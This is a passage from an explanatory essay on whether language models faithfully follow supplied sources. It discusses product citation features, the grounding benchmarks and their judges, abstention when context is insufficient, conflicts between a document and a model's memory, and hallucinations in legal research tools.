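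Another approach is to answer from the source first and label anything added. The tenant would get the dates from the agreement, then a separate note that local law may give tenants other rights. This is more useful, but the added part is closed-book answering and has the same risks. The labels may also be wrong. As with the memory markers of Jin and colleagues, even a correct label doesn't make a claim true.

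A third proposal is to make the model quote the relevant passages before it answers. The quotations show the user what the model found, and they put the important words close to where the answer begins. They also make the response longer and more expensive. If the model fails to quote clause 15, its answer will probably ignore the condition about unpaid rent, and the other quotations may make the reader less likely to notice the omission.

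Quoting first can be combined with either of the other rules. For a tenant, quotations followed by an answer with labelled additions seem best, because advice about a tenancy agreement often also depends on the law. A company summarizing its own records has less reason to allow additions.

### How current products do it

Google's Gemini Notebook, known as NotebookLM until July 2026, is built around documents that users upload. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) reports more than 30 million users. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook*, when a notebook contains many sources, the software retrieves the passages most relevant to the question and builds its response from them. This matters because notebooks can be very large. Google's *Frequently asked questions*, written before the name change, gave a limit of 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, or 25 million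 words in all. It also says that a citation to a very short source may point to the whole document instead of a passage.

The product's chat is designed to follow the strict rule. Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that responses use only data from the user's sources, and warns that the product may decline creative requests, such as rewriting the end of a short story. Users can hover over a citation to see the quoted text, or select it to read the passage in context.

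The same help page describes newer, experimental functions that can search the web, run code and work without any uploaded sources. Gemini Notebook users therefore can't assume that every answer comes only from the documents in the notebook, and need to look at the citations.

Anthropic offers developers a feature that links claims in an answer to the passages they cite. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that the system divides each document into sentences, or uses divisions the developer supplies. The model writes its answer with citations in a standard format, and software converts these into the exact text and its location, such as a page number. If the document contains "The grass is green", the phrase "the grass is green" in the answer links to that sentence, while the introductory words "According to the document" have no link.

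Because the software copies the quoted text from the document, the model can't misquote it. Anthropic also states that the feature never cites a document or location that the developer didn't provide, and that in its own tests the feature produced more complete and more precise citations than prompting alone. A cited sentence may still not support the claim attached to it.

The feature has other limits. It can't cite a scanned page with no readable text. The model receives a document's title and any background notes but can't cite them, so a developer who puts the date of the agreement only in the title will get no citation for it. If a developer asks for only structured data, the answer may contain few citations or none. The system doesn't guarantee a citation for each extracted value, so Anthropic advises developers to check that each has at least one. Uncited text could be a harmless connecting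 phrase or something the model added from its weights.

Vectara sells a detector that scores how well a source supports a text and a separate tool that corrects errors. Developers can run both on answers from any company's model. This adds a check that doesn't depend on the model that wrote the answer, though the detector can also be wrong.

### What the FACTS test measures

Google researchers introduced a test of grounding in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request answerable from the document, and an instruction to use only that document. The requests cover question answering, summarizing and rewriting in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Language models judge the responses, first disqualifying any that don't properly address the request. Each remaining response passes only if it contains no unsupported claim.

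This is a demanding standard for a long answer. If a response made 20 claims, each with an independent 98.5% chance of being supported, it would pass only about 74% of the time (0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74). A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that 26% of a model's claims are unsupported.

Cheng and colleagues updated the judges in December 2025 and placed the test in a larger suite that also includes difficult closed-book questions. The table shows ten of the 15 models they tested.

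| Model | Grounding | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. In March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. But newer models are not always more faithful. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

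The two columns correlate only loosely, at about 0.33 across all 15 models. GPT-5 mini answered just 16% of the closed-book questions correctly but beat o3, which answered 57%, by 22 points on grounding. This is encouraging for separating knowledge from reasoning, because it suggests that a model can follow a source well without having stored many facts.

The comparison is limited because a low closed-book score can reflect abstention as well as missing knowledge, and because even the weakest of these models stores a great deal of knowledge. The people who wrote the grounding prompts also avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. Stored knowledge would probably help most in understanding a document on those tasks, and a model that stored few facts would need to be tested on them. The prompt writers might have excluded the email deadline in the tenancy example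 because it needed too much calculation.

### How far to trust the judges

Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 responses. People considered 252 of these grounded and 68 not. These counts and those below are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly rejected, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
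| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini missed about half of the ungrounded responses, and most of the responses GPT-5 rejected were grounded. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would have caught no ungrounded responses. The researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

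If these error rates applied to every model, a model that was always faithful would score about 78% and one that was never faithful about 42%, before any disqualifications. Those can't be the true limits, since o3 and o4-mini scored below 42%. Disqualified responses may explain part of that, and the judges probably make different errors on different models' writing. GPT-5.2's 76% could still be much closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

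The judges might also favour their own writing. The researchers used two judges to reduce this bias, but both also took the test and came second and third on grounding. GPT-5.1 and o3 scored low despite coming from the same company as a judge, so that connection isn't enough to do well.

Automatic judges may need examples to improve. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, which judges a new response using other responses to the same source in which people have already marked the hallucinations. Its judgments agreed with people's notably more often than those of existing automatic methods did. But people must annotate responses for every source, so the method suits a fixed test better than a product that handles whatever a user uploads.

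### Whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful

Vectara's leaderboard suggests that models built for reasoning are worse at summarizing. The version it launched in late 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles, about half of them complex, with lengths of up to 32,000 tokens. Each model summarizes every article in no more than a fifth of its length. Vectara's detector then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

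hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles the model summarized

Refusals don't count, so Vectara also reports how many articles each model summarized. Its main chart leaves out models that summarized fewer than 95%.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Longer and more complex articles caused more hallucinations.

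Part of the difference could come from the rule against inference. A model that reasons about an article may combine two passages and state the result, as the tenancy answer does with the email deadline. The detector might then count a correct inference as a hallucination, which would be the correct label under Vectara's instructions. Longer summaries could also explain part of the difference. If each statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, 5% of summaries with five statements will contain an error, compared with 13% of those with 14 statements. Vectara's published results don't test either of these possible explanations.

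The results of Cheng and colleagues' grounding test don't fit a simple rule, because reasoning models scored both highest and lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, while o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, scored 45.6%.

The models in all these comparisons differ in size, training and style as well as in reasoning. A fairer test would have one model summarize the same articles with reasoning switched on and off, as Gekhman and colleagues did for closed-book recall. Until someone does this with reliable judges, the safest conclusion is that reasoning skill doesn't guarantee a faithful summary, and that some strong reasoning models summarize less faithfully than much smaller models.

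### Training models to follow a source

Developers can also reward faithfulness in post-training, but a careless reward would encourage vagueness. Suppose a response earns a point only if the source supports every claim in it. The response with 20 claims, each 98.5% likely to be supported, would earn an average of 0.74 points, while a response with one such claim would earn 0.985. The model would learn to give answers like the one about wind energy. A reward that copied the two stages of the FACTS test, and gave nothing to a response that failed to address the request, would remove most of that incentive. But the judge's errors would still affect the reward. GPT-5 rejected 27% of the grounded responses in the comparison with people, so a judge like it would often penalize a model for a good answer.

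*Digital Metabolism* and the Large Memory Language Models show that training can make a model take a fact from its context instead of its weights. But in both cases, the model received the fact in a short, direct form. A tenant's question is harder, because the model has to find the relevant clauses in a long agreement and identify where one limits another.

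## When the supplied material lacks the answer or contradicts the model

In the tenancy agreement example, the document contained the answer, and the model had stored nothing that conflicted with it. For many real questions, one of these conditions doesn't hold. This matters for the proposal to separate knowledge from reasoning, whose fourth premise is that the material a model looks up will contain the answer and that the model will follow it.

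### When the answer is missing

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The context doesn't have to be true, so software can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

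For the study, people labelled whether the context in 115 difficult examples was sufficient to answer the question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time. The model then labelled three larger sets of questions. In FreshQA, only 77.4% of questions came with sufficient context, even though people had chosen the web pages by hand. In Musique, whose questions combine facts from several passages, the share was 44.6%.

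The table shows how three leading models of 2024 did on the 115 examples, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

| Model | Right, sufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context | Right, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
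| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

With insufficient context, Claude and Gemini gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions, while GPT-4o's error rate barely rose.

### Whether partial material is worse than none

Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the same study, that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a whole set of questions and the second covers only those for which the retrieved material fell short, which are probably harder. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) nonetheless repeats them as a rise in the error rate.

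Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less once they had retrieved material. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Abstaining less is not a problem when the additional answers are correct. For a small Mistral model, retrieval reduced wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on another dataset, HotpotQA.

A fairer test is to ask the same question with and without a page. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) did this in *CLADE* with questions such as which disease a drug treats. Models chose between five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". Some pages gave only the disease's family. For lovastatin, for example, a page might give hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Other pages described the drug but mentioned neither the disease nor its family. The table shows how each kind of page changed the results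 of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, compared with no page.

| Change, in percentage points | Page with no clue to the answer | Page that names only the family |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | +28.5 | +14.7 |
| Wrong | −18.8 | −11.0 |
| Right | −9.8 | −3.7 |

The models therefore gave fewer wrong answers with partial material than with none, but they were less cautious than when the page contained no clue to the answer. About half the answers they gave after reading a partial page were wrong.

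The two kinds of page came with different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 pages that did name the disease. When they replaced the disease's name with its family's name, the models abstained 17.4 points less often and answered wrongly 5.1 points more often than when they deleted the sentence. A family name seems to make a question look answerable because it narrows the choice. The effect was strongest for families with 20 or fewer members. When a page said only that moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, all five models in the study picked a particular bacterial pneumonia.

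A model can occasionally be less cautious with partial material than with none. On questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate which others, a page that named only the genus or family lowered abstention by 2.3 points compared with no page.

### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Telling models to abstain doesn't solve this problem. When Rayeed and colleagues told the models to abstain if a page named only a broad category, abstention rose by 15.2 points on such pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that contained the answer.

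Joren and colleagues propose using a separate program to decide whether to withhold the model's answer. The program predicts the risk of an error from a label for whether the context is sufficient and the model's own estimate that its answer is right, and it withholds the answer if the risk is too high. Withholding every answer that lacks sufficient context would discard many correct ones, because the leading models still got 35–62% of such questions right in the larger sets, partly from stored knowledge. Among the answers given, the program raised the proportion that were correct by 2–10%.

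Training the model itself to abstain made it abstain less often. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 Musique examples after replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. Its abstention rate on test questions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%. One possible reason is that many of the remaining answers also lacked support in the context, so the training still taught the model to guess.

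Newer models do better on simple cases. *SAGE-QA* (2026) gave models 10,000 questions from a standard reading test, each with a passage. A Claude model answered 8.5% of the questions whose passage lacked the answer, and a Gemini model answered 11.3%. Open models without special training answered 29–51%. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, 12 models with up to 32 billion weights answered 40.0–99.3% of questions with insufficient passages, despite instructions to reply "unanswerable".

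*DeclineCraft* (2026) mostly finds that retrieval makes models more likely to abstain. On unanswerable questions, Gemini 3 Flash abstained 3.7% of the time without retrieval, 71.3% after a single search and 66.7% when it could search repeatedly. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 43.0%, 70.3% and 52.7%. Other OpenAI and Google models followed the same pattern. A single search seems to reveal that the answer is missing, while further searches may return more of the partial material that encourages guessing.

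A model can also follow its instructions too strictly to be useful. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied passages. Given three off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs, though it could answer 83.7% of the questions from memory. With ordinary retrieved passages, it was about six percentage points less accurate than with no passages, because the search sometimes missed facts the model knew, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The model was right to abstain under the instruction, but for well-known facts the instruction did more harm than good.

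### When the document contradicts the model

Sometimes the supplied material contradicts an answer the model has stored. Both answers then compete to influence the next token. Researchers have found that some heads, the parallel units in the network's attention layers, favour the supplied material, while others favour stored facts. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Developers therefore can't rely on turning off a few "memory heads" to make a model follow its source.

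In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured whether models keep their own answer or adopt the document's when the two conflict. They asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, first without a document and then with one. They also altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts, multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names either slightly or absurdly, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

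| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer when its own was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document contradicted it, but they often gave up right answers too. They were more likely to follow the document when they had given their own answer a low probability, and less likely when the document's answer was far from theirs.

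GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It answered 20 mg from memory, then corrected this to 30 mg after reading the original document. When the researchers changed the dose in the document to 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg again. When they changed it to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. The model rejected a tenfold error, which a nurse would probably notice, but accepted a smaller one that a nurse might miss.

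Other studies have reached different conclusions about how readily models follow a document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the quality of the false evidence. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent, coherent false passages, they followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* cites an experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on questions that called for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context plausibly contradicted that knowledge.

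### When a model should follow the document

Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens US labels must declare. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. A model that learned mainly from older text may have stored eight, and it should follow a current page that gives nine but not the altered page about olanzapine. Both pages give a number somewhat higher than one that is or was correct, so the model can't decide which page to follow by plausibility alone.

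The right choice depends on how reliable the two sources are. Suppose the document is right with probability d and the stored answer with probability m, and that their errors are independent and never coincide. If they disagree, then

P(document is right | they disagree) = d(1 − m) ÷ (1 − dm)

Suppose a document is right 95% of the time and the model's stored answer is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When the two disagree, the document is right 88% of the time. If the stored answer is right 99% of the time, the document is right in only 16% of disagreements. Under these assumptions, the model should follow whichever source is more reliable.

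To apply this rule, a model needs calibrated confidence, and it should be less confident about facts that may have changed since its training. Models don't seem to do this well. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that documents were least effective at changing models' answers about facts that vary over time or are in dispute. Those are often the facts for which people supply a document. Including the document's date and publisher in the context would at least give the model some basis for deciding. When it still can't tell which source is right, it can attribute the claim to the document and mention the disagreement.

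A model can notice a disagreement between the supplied material and what it knows only if it has stored something about the subject, which is a problem for the cognitive core. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on questions with five passages each. In one condition, no passage contained the answer. In another, one passage contained a planted wrong answer, such as "Anne Archer" in place of "Tami Lynn" as the singer of a song. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages lacked the answer, they answered at most 1% of the questions in the first condition but 41.6% in the second. In 63% of those cases, they repeated the planted answer.

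Setiawan counts all these answers as failures, which is harsh because the prompt told the models to use only the passages. An answer that repeated the planted name was false but faithful to the passages. The models also had little basis for rejecting that name, since they could answer only 12% of these questions correctly from memory.

Setiawan then made each model answer again without the passages, and withheld its first answer if the two clearly conflicted and the model was at least 50% confident in the second. The effect depended on how much the model could recall:

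| Model and questions | Answered despite the planted error | After comparison with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions people typed into Google | 74.3% | 10.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 13.0% |

Phi abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, so there were almost no answers to compare. A cognitive core would likewise have no answer of its own for most obscure facts. It would have little outdated knowledge to conflict with a newer document, but also little basis for catching a document's mistakes.

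The comparison with memory had a serious drawback even where it worked. Averaged over all the models and questions, it withheld about half of the right answers the models had given from sound passages. A core could instead compare several documents with each other, which requires no stored facts. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the altered document less often, but their overall accuracy also fell.

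### Legal research tools

Lawyers need answers based on real, current authorities, and companies have sold them tools with that promise. LexisNexis, for example, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools, each of which retrieves documents from a legal database (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025). The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, and graded the answers by hand.

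| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without sources. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect, meaning it contains a false statement about the law, or misgrounded, meaning it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it correctly stated that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A correct statement with no citation counts as incomplete.

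By this definition, an answer can link to a real case and still contain a hallucination. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that had struck it down.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, for instance by presenting one party's position as the court's. Both parts of the fourth premise can therefore fail in practice.

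Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so their rates don't describe everyday use. The companies have also changed their products since. More recent accounts suggest that the same kinds of error still occur. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite real cases for principles the cases don't support. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

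The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count includes matters involving general chatbots, and it rises when more people use AI or courts look harder for errors, so it doesn't measure how often the tools fail. The rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

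### Whether people check the sources

Defenders of grounding can reply that errors in grounded answers are easier to catch. To check a closed-book answer, a reader first has to find a source, whereas a grounded answer comes with one. The tenant who is told to give notice by 29 September can look at clauses 14 and 22.

This is an advantage, but checking takes time. An invented case is easy to expose because a search won't find it. To expose a misgrounded citation, a lawyer has to read the case, work out what the court decided and confirm that no later decision overruled it. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers who do this for every claim lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Some claims also came without a link. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software removes citations to cases that are no longer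 good law, which would leave readers without a link to check for the claims most likely to be false.

Most users don't seem to check references much. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with users hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. These users seem to have judged answers mainly by how plausible they sounded, though a low rate of checking isn't necessarily careless, since not every answer needs it.

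Citations can also make people trust an answer more than they should. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because checking revealed problems or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

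Better interface design can help users check citations. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface in which a citation expands in place to show the supporting excerpt, and then the evidence that excerpt cites. People using it made substantially better corrections to AI-written claims than people using an ordinary tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. Even if the user doesn't check a citation, someone else can, such as the opposing lawyer or the judge.
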